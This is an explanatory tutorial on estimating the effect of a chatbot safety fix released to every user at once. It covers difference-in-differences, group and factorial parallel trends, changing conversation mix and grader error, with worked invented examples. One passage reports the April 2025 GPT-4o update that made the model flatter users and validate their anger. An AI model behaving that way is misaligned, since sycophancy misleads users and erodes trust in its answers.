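# Measuring a safety fix that reached every user at once: difference-in-differences without an untreated control

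## Measuring a fix that everyone receives at once

A *fix* is a change that the developer of an AI chatbot makes to the deployed model, or to the safeguards around it, to reduce harmful responses. To find out whether the fix worked, the developer samples conversations from before and after the release, and a *grader*, which may be a person or another model, labels the responses harmful or acceptable. The *harmful-output rate* is the number of harmful responses per 10,000 conversations. Even if this rate is lower in the month after the release than in the month before, it might have fallen without the fix.

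Economists and epidemiologists face the same problem with new laws and public-health measures, and one of their main tools is *difference-in-differences*. The method takes the change in an outcome in a treated group and subtracts the change over the same period in an untreated group. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace it to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s and call it the most common design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. But a developer has no untreated group after a *universal rollout*, in which every user and every kind of prompt gets the fix at the same time.

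### The rate with the fix and the rate without it

The effect of the fix in the month after the release is the rate with the fix minus the rate that month would have had without it. Statisticians call these two rates *potential outcomes*. A fix that works lowers the rate, so its effect is negative. Nobody can observe the rate without the fix for people who got it, so every method in this field is a way to estimate that rate.

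The usual target is the *average treatment effect on the treated*. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (Callaway, 2022) defines this as the mean difference between potential outcomes with and without the treatment, among those who received it. The effect can vary from person to person, so the fix may help people in crisis a great deal and do nothing for people asking about recipes. After a universal rollout, "the treated" means everyone, though a developer can also target the average effect within one group of users or prompts.

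### What an untreated group contributes

In an invented example, a developer ships a fix in its phone app and leaves its website on the old version. The app's harmful-output rate falls from 300 to 200, while the website's falls from 250 to 220.

Looking at the app alone, the developer would credit the fix with a fall of 100. Comparing the app with the website after the release would give a fall of only 20, but this understates the effect because the app started with a higher rate. Difference-in-differences uses only the website's change of −30. If the app's rate would also have fallen by 30 without the fix, it would have been 270. It was 200, so the effect is −70.

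The reasoning in steps:

1. Effect = app's rate after, with the fix − app's rate after, without the fix.
2. Subtract the app's rate before from both terms, which leaves the difference unchanged. Effect = app's observed change − the change the app would have shown without the fix.
3. Replace that last, unobserved change with the website's observed change. Effect = −100 − (−30) = −70.

Step 3 assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the treatment, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, go through the same derivation and list two further assumptions. Consistency means that the recorded outcome for a treated person is that person's outcome under the treatment. No anticipation means that the treatment did not affect outcomes before it began. They also warn against overstating what the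 method can do. It can remove a stable difference between two groups even when nobody has measured the cause of that difference, but only if parallel trends holds, and the design does not guarantee that.

Comparing against an untreated group can change even the sign of the estimated effect. Baker and colleagues use the example of the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In the states that expanded it, deaths per 100,000 adults aged 20 to 64 rose from 322.7 in 2013 to 326.5 in 2014, so a before-and-after comparison would make the expansion look harmful. But deaths rose more in the states that did not expand it, from 376.4 to 382.7, so the difference-in-differences estimate is a reduction of 2.6 deaths per 100,000. Baker and colleagues offer this as a teaching example, not as a good estimate of Medicaid's effect. The standard error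 is 1.5, and the estimate becomes +0.1 if every county is weighted equally.

### Why fixes go to everyone

Suppose the fix reaches the website on the same day as the app. The website's change now includes the effect of the fix, so it no longer shows what would have happened without one, and step 3 fails. For a related case, in which units adopt a treatment at different times until all of them have it, Callaway advises dropping the periods after the last adoption because they have no comparison group. With a universal rollout, that would discard every month after the release. Shahn and Hatfield (2025), in *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings*, call this arrangement a *pre-post design* and note that researchers have conventionally considered its evidence inferior.

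Developers accept this for understandable reasons. One is urgency, which can leave too little time to design a controlled study. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

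A holdback, in which a small random share of users stays on the old version for a time, is also hard to defend ethically. If the developer believes that the old version gives dangerous answers to people in crisis, keeping some of them on it to measure the fix looks like experimenting on them. But this objection assumes that the fix works, and the April update was also meant as an improvement. A holdback can therefore sometimes be defended.

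When OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users who all shared a single default model, so any change to it reached everyone. Having a single default is more a convenience than a technical necessity. OpenAI had tried the April update on a small number of users before launching it, so it could serve two versions at once.

### Change = untreated trend + effect

Without an untreated group, the developer still has each group's *pre-post change*, its rate after the fix minus its rate before. Step 2 above, rearranged, gives what this change consists of:

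**pre-post change = untreated trend + effect**

The *untreated trend* is the change the group's rate would have shown over the same period without the fix. The equation is arithmetic, so it holds for any group, whatever the fix did, as long as the fix did not affect the "before" rate. After a universal rollout, the developer knows the left-hand side but neither term on the right.

The example used throughout is invented. A developer releases a fix to all users on one day and tracks two groups of conversations. Group A is mental-health crisis conversations (25% of the total), and group B is medical-advice conversations (75%). The last column is the average of the two groups, weighted by these shares, which are held constant.

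| Harmful responses per 10,000 conversations (invented) | Group A | Group B | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth month before the fix | 490 | 240 | 302.5 |
| Third month before | 460 | 210 | 272.5 |
| Second month before | 430 | 180 | 242.5 |
| Last month before | 400 | 150 | 212.5 |
| Month after | 240 | 110 | 142.5 |
| Pre-post change | −160 | −40 | −70 |

Group B's change of −40 could be an untreated trend of zero plus an effect of −40. It could also be a trend of −40 and a fix that did nothing, or a trend of −60 and a fix that made matters worse by 20. If harmful responses would have increased by 20 without the fix, its effect was −60. The same ambiguity applies to group A, with larger numbers.

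Crediting the fix with the whole change assumes that the rates would not have changed at all without it. That is a poor assumption here, because both groups' rates had been falling by 30 a month and would have had to stop falling on release day. The developer could also subtract B's change from A's. If both rates would have changed by the same amount without the fix, this gives the difference between the fix's effects in the two groups, but not the size of either effect, which the developer also wanted to know.

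### What moves a chatbot's untreated trend

In many policy studies a year or two of background drift is modest. A chatbot's harmful-output rate can drift a good deal within months.

A model's harmful-output rate can fall while its behaviour stays the same, because the people using it change. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, and requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. They also followed about 12,000 individual users, whose habits barely changed. Most of the shift came from new users who differed from the earlier ones. In the invented example, if group A's share of conversations dropped from 25% to 15% and both groups kept their old rates of 400 and 150, the overall rate would fall from 212.5 to 187.5.

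What people ask also changes, and over longer periods this seems to happen even among established users. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected 825,000 exchanges from 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories. Between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o models, health topics grew by 33% and mental-health topics by 19%. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) describes a similar broadening towards reflective and personal subjects. This is in tension with the finding that users' habits tend to persist, though Karnam and colleagues recruited only fairly heavy users, whose activity spanned almost two years on average, against six months in the Copilot study. Restricting the analysis to long-standing users would therefore remove the newcomers but not any drift in what the old users ask. Splitting conversations by topic does not fully solve the problem either,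 because the conversations within a topic can become milder or more severe.

Other product changes arrive in the same weeks as the fix. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress (*Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, 2025). A month earlier, it had promised that within the next month it would add parental controls and route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). Changes the developer would have shipped without the fix are part of the untreated trend. If the developer counts all the changes together as the fix, the equation still holds, but it gives their combined effect.

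A change in the grader can also move the measured rate when the responses stay the same. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that its definitions and measurement tools evolve, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones, and that small differences in measurement matter a lot for such rare events. For example, suppose that in group B, with one graded response per conversation, 50 in every 10,000 responses are truly harmful, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable ones. It will record a rate of about 150 per 10,000. A grader that wrongly flags only 0.6% will record about 110, a drop equal to group B's entire fall, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

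News events can do the same within days, as happened with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Around the end of 2025, many users were asking it to undress people in photographs. The Decoder, a technology news site, dates the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, describes requests escalating throughout December. AI Forensics sampled Grok's images on X between 25 December and 1 January and found that about half showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%.

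AI Forensics infers that X had put some safeguards in place, and a fall of that size in two weeks makes this likely. It is unclear how much of the fall the safeguards explain, because other things changed too. On 9 January X had restricted image generation to paying subscribers, and verified users' share of generations rose from 22% to virtually 100%, so the people making requests were largely different. Musk had publicly threatened users who made illegal content, and French and British authorities had opened investigations. The craze may also have faded by itself.

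### What hangs on the answer

On 14 January, X announced technical restrictions for all users on editing images of real people. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes a European Commission spokesperson promising to assess whether the changes effectively protect people in the EU. To assess this, a regulator needs to know how much of any fall in the rate was caused by the restrictions, because a fall caused by a fading craze gives no protection against the next one.

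The developer also has to decide whether to keep the fix, whether to extend it to other products, and whether to continue working on the problem. If it credits the fix with a fall that would have happened anyway, it may move its staff elsewhere while people in crisis still get bad answers. If the rate would have risen without the fix, a fix that held it level will look useless, and the developer may remove it. Suppose the fix in the example also makes the model refuse some reasonable medical questions. An effect of −40 in group B might justify those refusals, but an effect of zero would not, and a fall from 150 to 110 is compatible with either effect.

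## What comparing two groups' changes identifies

In the running example, the *contrast* (group A's change minus group B's) is −160 − (−40) = −120. It equals the difference between the fix's effects in the two groups if both rates would have changed by the same amount without the fix, an assumption called *group parallel trends*.

Data *identify* a quantity if, under stated assumptions, a large enough sample would narrow it down to a single value. Under group parallel trends, the two groups' rates identify the difference between the fix's effects on the two groups, but neither effect separately.

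Shahn (2023) proved this in a short note, *Subgroup Difference in Differences to Identify Effect Modification Without a Control Group*, but doubted that such a simple result was new. Xu, Zhao and Ding (2024) reached it independently and developed a fuller theory in *Factorial Difference-in-Differences*, which is to appear in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. They call the design factorial because it has two factors, group and exposure to the event, as some experiments do. Shahn and Hatfield use the term *group difference-in-differences* and suspect that practitioners have computed such contrasts countless times, some from sound common sense and some in error.

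### The proof

The proof assumes group parallel trends, along with consistency and no anticipation, which ordinary difference-in-differences also assumes. No anticipation would fail if, for instance, the developer had tried parts of the fix on some users in the month before the release.

1. Start from the definition. Contrast = (A's rate after − A's rate before) − (B's rate after − B's rate before).
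2. Subtract A's untreated trend from the first bracket and B's untreated trend from the second. Group parallel trends makes these two amounts equal, so the contrast stays the same. Contrast = (A's change − A's untreated trend) − (B's change − B's untreated trend).
3. Write each untreated trend as the rate after without the fix, minus the rate before. By no anticipation, this rate before is the one the developer recorded, so it cancels within each bracket. Contrast = (A's rate after − A's rate after without the fix) − (B's rate after − B's rate after without the fix).
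4. By consistency, the recorded rates after the release are rates with the fix, so each bracket is now the effect of the fix in that group. Contrast = A's effect − B's effect.

In the usual notation, Y₀ and Y₁ are the outcomes before and after, Y₁(1) and Y₁(0) are the later outcomes with and without the fix, and E[… | A] is an average over group A. The result is then:

**E[Y₁ − Y₀ | A] − E[Y₁ − Y₀ | B] = E[Y₁(1) − Y₁(0) | A] − E[Y₁(1) − Y₁(0) | B]**

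None of the steps requires the groups to have similar rates. A can start at 400 and B at 150, as long as the gap between them would have stayed the same without the fix. Shahn and Hatfield describe one simple model that meets this condition, in which each group has its own fixed level and anything else that happens in a given month shifts every group by the same amount.

The proof concerns averages, so it also works when the developer samples different conversations each month. But the untreated trend then includes any change in the group's mix of conversations. If people in more severe crises start using the chatbot without a similar change among people with medical questions, group parallel trends fails even if the model responds to each kind of message as before.

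Shahn calls the assumption "extremely strong and untestable", and adds that it is neither stronger nor weaker than the one behind ordinary difference-in-differences. After a universal rollout, however, the developer can observe neither group's untreated trend, whereas having an untreated group would let it observe one of them.

### Why the size of each effect drops out

Bonander (2026), in *Heterogeneous Policy Effects in Comparative Case Studies with Treated-Unit Microdata*, puts the argument in two equations. Write δ for the untreated trend that the groups share and τ for the effect in each group. In the running example:

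**−160 = δ + τ(A)**

**−40 = δ + τ(B)**

These are two equations with three unknowns. Subtracting one from the other removes δ and leaves τ(A) − τ(B) = −120. But any value of δ will satisfy both equations if the two effects adjust to match:

| Shared untreated trend (invented) | Effect in group A | Effect in group B |
|---|---|---|
| +50 | −210 | −90 |
| 0 | −160 | −40 |
| −30 | −130 | −10 |
| −40 | −120 | 0 |
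| −100 | −60 | +60 |

The row for −30 assumes that the decline of the earlier months continued. The row for +50 would fit a month in which a news event drew riskier conversations to the chatbot. The row for −100 would fit a month in which the developer also loosened the grader. In that case, the fix would have made group B worse by 60. Since B has three quarters of the conversations, the fix would have raised the overall rate by 30, even though the measured rate fell in both groups. Grading more conversations would not help the developer choose between the rows, because a larger sample would only make the estimates of −160 and −40 more precise.

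The one limit on the list is that a rate cannot go below zero. Without the fix, B's rate of 150 could have fallen by at most 150, so if A's untreated trend was the same, the fix must have lowered A's rate by at least 10. This limit has little practical use, since A's effect would be that small only if harmful medical answers would have disappeared within a month on their own.

Subtracting one group's change from the other's removes everything that moved both groups by the same amount. This is useful because a change in the grader that lowered both measured rates by 40 would not affect the contrast. But the subtraction also removes any part of the fix's effect that the groups share. The contrast would be zero whether the fix lowered both rates by 100 or did nothing.

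In 1967 Frederic Lord posed a statistical puzzle with the same structure. He imagined a university that wants to know how its dining hall food affects students' weight, and whether the effect differs between men and women. It weighs all the students in September and again in June. They all eat the food, and neither group's average weight changes.

One statistician concludes that the food had no effect on anyone. A second adjusts for September weight and finds a larger effect on men. In slides for a talk on factorial difference-in-differences, Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement to what each statistician assumes about June weights without the food. The first assumes they would have matched the September weights, while the second assumes they would have followed a particular formula based on September weight and sex. Under group parallel trends, the contrast of zero means only that the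 food affected men and women equally. It could still have affected both, for example if everyone would have lost three kilograms without it.

### What −120 means under other assumptions

If the untreated trends were not equal, the contrast contains the difference between them:

**contrast = (A's effect − B's effect) + (A's untreated trend − B's untreated trend)**

Suppose that without the fix, A's rate would have fallen by 130 and B's by 10. Then the fix lowered both rates by 30, and the whole contrast of −120 comes from the difference in untreated trends. The two pre-post changes could be exactly the same if the trends were equal and the effects differed by 120, so we can't tell the two cases apart from those changes alone.

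"Parallel trends" is also an incomplete phrase. It leaves open the conditions under which the groups would have changed equally: without the fix, with the fix throughout, or while moving from one to the other. Shahn and Hatfield work through the possibilities systematically. They take eight arrangements of who receives a treatment and when, cross them with five parallel-trends assumptions, and derive what the contrast measures in each of the forty combinations. A universal rollout is the arrangement they call pre-post, and for it the five assumptions give:

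| Both groups would have changed by the same amount if… | The contrast is then… |
|---|---|
| neither had the fix in either month | A's effect minus B's effect in the month after the release |
| both had the fix in both months | A's effect minus B's effect if they had had the fix in the month before the release |
| both had no fix in the first month and the fix in the second | zero |
| both had the fix in the first month and lost it in the second | the two months' effects added together in A, minus the same sum in B |
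| each had in the second month what it had in the first | A's effect minus B's effect in the month after the release |

The second and fourth rows need the further assumption that having the fix in one month does not change responses in the next. The fifth row repeats the first because neither group had the fix at the start. Shahn and Hatfield could not think of a use for the quantity in the fourth row.

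The zero in the third row follows from the assumption. Both groups actually went from no fix to the fix, so assuming that they would have changed equally under that sequence means assuming that their observed changes are equal, which makes the difference zero. In the running example the changes are −160 and −40, so the assumption is false unless sampling error explains the gap.

To justify the comparison, a developer needs to argue that crisis and medical conversations would have followed similar trends without the update. A developer might instead argue that the two groups "should respond similarly to the update", and may not notice that this assumes similar effects on both. If the untreated trends are also equal, the comparison will then find little or no difference.

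### The same number from a regression

Many published studies report the contrast as a coefficient in a *two-way fixed-effects regression*. Such a regression gives every unit its own baseline level and every period its own shift common to all units. It then adds a term that equals 1 for group A after the event and 0 otherwise. For two groups and two months:

**rate = group's level + month's shift + b × (group A, after the release)**

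There are four rates and four numbers to fit, so the fit is exact. B's level is 150 and A's is 400. B fell from 150 to 110, so the second month's shift is −40. That shift alone would take A from 400 to 360. A's actual rate was 240, so b = 240 − 360 = −120.

This is the contrast again, and Xu and colleagues show that the two always agree in this setting. Using a regression does not make −120 the effect of the fix in group A. The month's shift of −40 is not the effect of the fix in group B either, because it combines B's untreated trend with B's effect. Adding a variable for "has the fix" cannot separate the trend from the effect, because that variable would equal 1 in exactly the rows where "after the release" equals 1.

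Using all four months before the fix still gives a b of −120. A averaged 445 over those months and B averaged 195, so their changes become −205 and −85. b stays the same because the gap between the groups was 250 in every month before the release.

Researchers often describe such a regression as a difference-in-differences method, so readers may assume there was an untreated group. Xu and colleagues found this pattern in studies of the Industrial Revolution, the First World War and a famine in imperial Russia, all events that reached everyone in the data. They advise distinguishing the estimator, which is a calculation, from the research design, which includes the assumptions needed to interpret the calculation.

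### Does the group itself make the difference?

Suppose that group parallel trends holds and the fix did lower A's rate by 120 more than B's. The proof still does not show that the fix works better because a conversation is about a mental-health crisis.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the fix lowers the rate by 200 in conversations that open with a long message, whatever their topic, and does nothing in the rest. If 65% of crisis conversations (group A) and 5% of medical ones (group B) open that way, the average effects are −130 in A and −10 in B, as in the table row with a shared trend of −30. The difference of 120 is then due to the length of the opening message, not the topic. A developer who concluded that the fix suits emotional subjects might extend it to grief and relationship advice, when it would be better to find out why it fails after short opening messages.

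Xu and colleagues use two terms for this distinction. *Effect modification* is the difference between the fix's average effect on the conversations actually in A and its average effect on those actually in B. In the invented case it is −120. *Causal moderation* is the difference that the group characteristic itself makes, meaning how much the fix's effect would differ if every conversation were in A rather than B, with all else about it unchanged. In the invented case it is zero.

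To read the contrast as causal moderation, the developer needs a stronger assumption, which Xu and colleagues call *factorial parallel trends*. A conversation could in principle be in group A or group B, with or without the fix, which makes four combinations. The assumption is that under each combination, the conversations now in A and those now in B would show the same average change. Group parallel trends concerns only changes without the fix, with every conversation left in its current group.

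The invented case satisfies group parallel trends but violates the factorial version. If the medical conversations became crisis conversations but kept the same length of opening message, their rate would change by −40 with the fix, whereas the rate for the real crisis conversations changed by −160. In general, the factorial assumption rules out any unmeasured trait that is more common in one group and also related to how outcomes change. It would hold if something like a coin toss had put conversations into groups. Xu and colleagues call the assumption strong and untestable, and note that checking earlier trends can lend some support to ordinary parallel trends but not to the factorial version.

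The developer can partly separate differences in how the groups respond from differences in their make-up by adjusting for traits it has measured. *Group-Level Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes balancing chosen characteristics across the groups before comparing their effects. Balancing the length of opening messages would change the difference from −120 to zero, but the method can only balance characteristics the developer has recorded.

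For some groups, the causal question hardly makes sense. Xu and colleagues give a person's race and a locality's geography as characteristics that nobody can meaningfully change while holding the rest fixed, and recommend targeting effect modification in such cases. Conversation topics seem similar, because it is hard to say what a question about antibiotics would be if it were about a suicidal crisis and otherwise the same. The causal question is clearer for a product setting, such as whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, because the developer could switch it on or off for the same user.

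### Childhood immunisation during Covid

The Covid pandemic reached every country within a few months, much as a universal rollout reaches every user. Kim, Headley and Tozan (2024), in *The synergistic impact of Universal Health Coverage and Global Health Security*, asked whether countries with broad access to health care kept up childhood vaccination better. Their data were 16,205 observations of yearly coverage for 12 vaccines in 192 countries from 2015 to 2021. An index from 0 to 100 measured how well each country's health services reached its people. The 40 countries that scored at least 75 were the high-coverage group, and the other 152 were the comparison group.

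After adjustment for income group and world region, immunisation fell by 1.14 percentage points less in the high-coverage group over 2020 and 2021 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.90). The difference was 0.92 points in 2020 and 1.37 in 2021.

Shahn and Hatfield point out that this one number has two possible readings:

- If Covid is the treatment, both groups went from untreated to treated. The pandemic then lowered immunisation by 1.14 points less in high-coverage countries than in the others.
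- If broad health coverage is the treatment, one group had it in both periods and the other in neither. Broad coverage then raised immunisation by 1.14 points more during the pandemic than before it.

The second reading assumes that the two groups would have had parallel trends if none of the countries had had broad coverage. Nobody can look for signs of this in the data, because the high-coverage countries had broad coverage throughout. Kim and colleagues checked whether the groups moved in parallel before 2020, and Shahn and Hatfield take this as a sign that Kim and colleagues had the first reading in mind.

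Even on the first reading, the result does not show that health coverage caused the difference. Kim and colleagues nonetheless claim causal moderation when they write that countries with high scores "prevented" a 1.14% reduction. The groups differ in many ways besides health coverage. For example, 38 of the 40 high-coverage countries were high-income, compared with 22 of the other 152. In the raw averages, immunisation hardly changed in the high-coverage group and fell by almost four points in the rest. The adjusted difference is about one point, which suggests that much of the raw gap is associated with income and region. An unmeasured factor, such as the quality of public administration, might account for some of the rest.

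The choice of cutoff is another weakness. Kim and colleagues tried values from 60 to 90 in steps of five and kept the lowest that gave a statistically significant difference. A result chosen because it was significant deserves less confidence than its interval suggests. Their earlier study, *Universal healthcare coverage and health service delivery* (Kim, Headley and Tozan, 2022), used a cutoff of 80, a longer period before the pandemic and a different regression. It estimated 2.70 points for 2020, about three times the later study's estimate for that year. It acknowledges that, unlike in a typical difference-in-differences design, the pandemic struck countries at both ends of the scale. But a few paragraphs later it says that the regression coefficient "quantifies the causal impact of [universal health coverage] on health system resilience".

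### Social capital in the Chinese famine

Xu and colleagues word their own application more carefully. It reanalyzes a 2022 study in which Cao, Xu and Zhang argued that social capital saved lives in China's Great Famine of 1958 to 1961. That study measured social capital by the number of genealogy books per person, a sign of strong family clans. The reanalysis covers 921 counties from 1954 to 1966 and compares death rates in the famine years with those of 1957. Its high group is the counties at or above the median number of books.

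Annual deaths per 1,000 people rose by 2.32 less in the high group than in the low group, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 3.75. The difference is 2.92 and 2.79 in two regressions that adjust for county characteristics such as grain production, urbanisation and education. Over the four famine years, these estimates amount to 9 to 12 fewer deaths per 1,000 people. For 1954 to 1956, when there was no famine, the same comparison with 1957 gives differences of about a third of a death per 1,000, with intervals that include zero.

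If group parallel trends holds, the famine raised mortality less in counties with more social capital. The claim that social capital *reduced* the famine's toll also requires the factorial assumption. That assumption would fail if, for example, counties with strong clans were also richer or better governed, and wealth or good government kept people alive. Xu and colleagues calculate that a hidden factor about as influential as the ones they measured would change the estimate only a little, which makes the causal claim more believable but does not establish it.

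The contrast leaves out the level, but that matters little in this study. The average death rate across these counties rose from 11.7 per 1,000 in 1957 to 29.5 in 1960. No ordinary trend would have caused that rise, so it shows that the famine killed people even without an untreated group. Group B's fall of 40 is much harder to interpret without an untreated group.

### When the difference is what one wants to know

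Sometimes researchers want to know the difference between effects itself. Shahn's main example concerns fairness. A state raises its minimum wage, and no other state records the outcome of interest, so there is no untreated group. Researchers can still ask whether women gained less than men. Shahn and Hatfield mention research on whether the expansion of Medicaid affected Black and white Americans' health differently. Comparing the two groups' changes could have addressed that question even if every state had expanded the programme at once. Shahn's other use for the comparison is testing a theory that predicts which group a policy will affect more.

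A regulator may ask a developer this kind of question too, such as whether a fix protected teenagers less than adults, or Spanish speakers less than English speakers. If the two groups' trends would have been equal without the fix, and the contrast shows a less favourable effect for teenagers, the developer has found a disparity and can start looking for the cause, even without knowing how well the fix worked for either group. A contrast near zero doesn't show that the fix worked, because a fix that failed both groups equally would produce the same result.

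Comparing two groups' changes can be better than using an untreated control, even when one exists. Suppose the developer ships the fix only in its app and redesigns the app in the same week. Comparing the app with the website would then measure the combined effect of the fix and the redesign. Comparing teenagers' change with adults' change inside the app removes the redesign's effect, if the redesign moved both groups' rates by the same amount. Shahn makes this argument for policies that coincide with other local changes.

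How the developer words its finding matters as much as the calculation. These are some sentences it might write about the running example, with what each one requires:

| Sentence | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "The harmful-output rate fell by 160 per 10,000 in crisis conversations and by 40 in medical ones." | Accurate measurement |
| "If both rates would have changed equally without the fix, its effect was 120 per 10,000 more favourable in crisis conversations than in medical ones." | Accurate measurement, consistency and no anticipation |
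| "The fix lowered the rate in crisis conversations by 120 per 10,000." | All of these, plus group parallel trends and no effect at all in medical conversations |
| "The fix worked better because the conversations were about a crisis." | Group parallel trends and factorial parallel trends, plus evidence that the fix worked |
| "Without an untreated group, we can learn nothing about the fix." | Nothing could support this, because under group parallel trends the contrast still measures a difference in effects |

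The second sentence is better because it states group parallel trends as a condition, so a reader who doubts the assumption knows what to dispute. It says "more favourable" because "the fix reduced harm more in crisis conversations" would imply that the fix also reduced harm in medical conversations, and in one row of the table above it increased harm there by 60. If the developer has room for another sentence, it should say that the comparison does not show how much of either fall the fix caused.

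## Choosing the groups, the outcome and the scale

Before computing the contrast, an analyst decides which conversations belong to each group, how to measure harm in them, and whether "the same change" means the same number of points or the same percentage. Any of these decisions can substantially change the −120.

### Groups that the fix cannot change

For the comparison to work, A and B must be the same groups before and after the release, so the fix itself must not move conversations from one to the other. Shahn therefore defines groups by baseline covariates, which are traits settled before the treatment.

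Sorting conversations by what the model said breaks this rule. Suppose that 20% of crisis conversations are severe, with a harmful-output rate of 1,200, and the rest are milder, with a rate of 200, which gives group A its overall rate of 400. The old model offered a helpline number only in the severe conversations. The fix makes the model offer it in a quarter of the milder ones too, and changes nothing else. An analyst who compares "helpline" with "no helpline" conversations will see the helpline group's rate fall from 1,200 to 700, because milder conversations have joined it, while the other group's rate stays at 200. The contrast is −500, although no response has become less harmful.

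Sorting by topic can go wrong in a similar way if the fix discourages people from asking about a topic. Suppose a fifth of group B's questions concern drug doses, with a rate of 550, and the others have a rate of 50, which gives 150 overall. If the new model lectures people who ask about doses, some will stop asking. If the share of dose questions drops to 12%, B's rate will fall to 110 even if the answers to each kind of question are as harmful as before. That reduction in harmful answers matters to users, but it would not come from better answers.

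Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres warn in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (2018) that splitting or discarding data by something the treatment can change distorts estimates, even in randomised experiments. Adding a control group would therefore not fix a comparison defined in this way.

A safer method is to label each conversation from the user's opening message alone, with the same classifier in both months. Opening messages can also change once users learn how the new model behaves, so data from the first weeks after the release are the most trustworthy. A stricter method sorts users by what they did before the release. This leaves out newcomers. It can also overstate the fix's effect, because people in crisis one month are often doing better the next, so their conversations would become milder even without the fix.

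Sometimes a trait affects the trend in the outcome, and the fix changes that trait. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, study this problem in workers who lose their jobs. Occupation affects how earnings grow, but losing a job can change a person's occupation. Adjusting for occupation after the job loss biases the estimate, and leaving occupation out amounts to assuming that it doesn't affect earnings growth. Their methods give estimates of the earnings loss about 30% smaller than either of these approaches. One method uses the trait's value from before the treatment, which is valid under certain conditions. The other needs untreated people to show how the trait would have changed, so it can't be used after a universal rollout. A developer who wants to compare users with similar habits should use data on those habits from before the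 release.

### When the mix inside a group changes

Most monitoring involves grading a new sample of conversations each month. Statisticians call such data *repeated cross-sections*, as opposed to a *panel*, which follows the same units over time. With repeated cross-sections, the trend a group would have followed without the fix includes any change in the group's mix of conversations.

Many difference-in-differences methods assume that the mix of people in each group is stable. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) illustrates the danger with research on how the file-sharing service Napster affected music sales. Early internet users were younger, richer and better educated than those who came online later. Average spending on music among internet users would have fallen as the newcomers arrived, even without Napster, and an analyst who ignored this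 would blame Napster for too much of the decline.

In the running example, suppose that severe crises became rarer in the month of the release, for reasons unrelated to the fix:

| Crisis conversations (invented) | Share before | Rate before | Share after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20% | 1,200 | 10% | 960 |
| Milder | 80% | 200 | 90% | 160 |
| All of group A | 100% | 400 | 100% | 240 |

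The changed mix alone would have lowered group A's rate from 400 to 300. If nothing similar happened in group B, the untreated trends differ by 100 and the group parallel trends assumption fails.

Reweighting the later sample to match the earlier mix corrects for this. Each severe conversation after the release counts double (20/10), and each milder one counts 0.89 times (80/90). A's reweighted rate is 0.2 × 960 + 0.8 × 160 = 320, so its change is −80 instead of −160. If B's mix stayed the same, the contrast shrinks from −120 to −40.

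The analyst could also hold the mix at its later shares. A's rate then falls from 300 to 240, and the contrast is −20. Both answers are correct, for different populations, so the analyst should choose one in advance. Bonander uses the population after the policy began, and distinguishes between giving each group its own fixed mix, which shows how the effects differ between the groups as they are, and giving both groups one common mix, which shows how the effects would differ if the groups had the same make-up. A common mix requires every kind of conversation in it to occur in both groups.

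Reweighting works only for traits the developer recorded and kinds of conversation that were present in both months. The developer should judge severity from what the user wrote before the model replied. If the fix itself drove people in severe crisis away, reweighting will hide that. Sant'Anna and Xu show that methods that allow for a changing mix also give noisier estimates when the mix was in fact stable. They offer a statistical test that compares these estimates with ones that assume a stable mix.

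### What counts as harmful, and who decides

The outcome has to mean the same thing in both months. Developers often write a new rubric along with a fix. If that rubric requires every crisis answer to include a helpline number, graders will mark down the old model for omitting it, whether or not its answers did harm. The analyst should also grade the same number of responses per conversation in both months, because a fix that makes conversations longer could otherwise raise the count of harmful responses.

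Graders make two kinds of error. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful responses that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the standard formula for the result, with rates as fractions:

**measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

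The table applies it to the running example, taking the example's rates as the true ones.

| Grader (invented) | A's measured rates | B's measured rates | A's change | B's change | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 400 → 240 | 150 → 110 | −160 | −40 | −120 |
| Sensitivity 0.8, specificity 0.995 throughout | 368 → 241 | 169 → 137 | −127 | −32 | −95 |
| The same, but specificity drops to 0.99 at the rollout | 368 → 290 | 169 → 187 | −78 | +18 | −96 |
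| The same, but sensitivity drops to 0.7 at the rollout | 368 → 217 | 169 → 126 | −151 | −43 | −108 |

If the error rates stay constant, each measured change equals the true change multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.795 here. The contrast is therefore smaller but keeps its sign.

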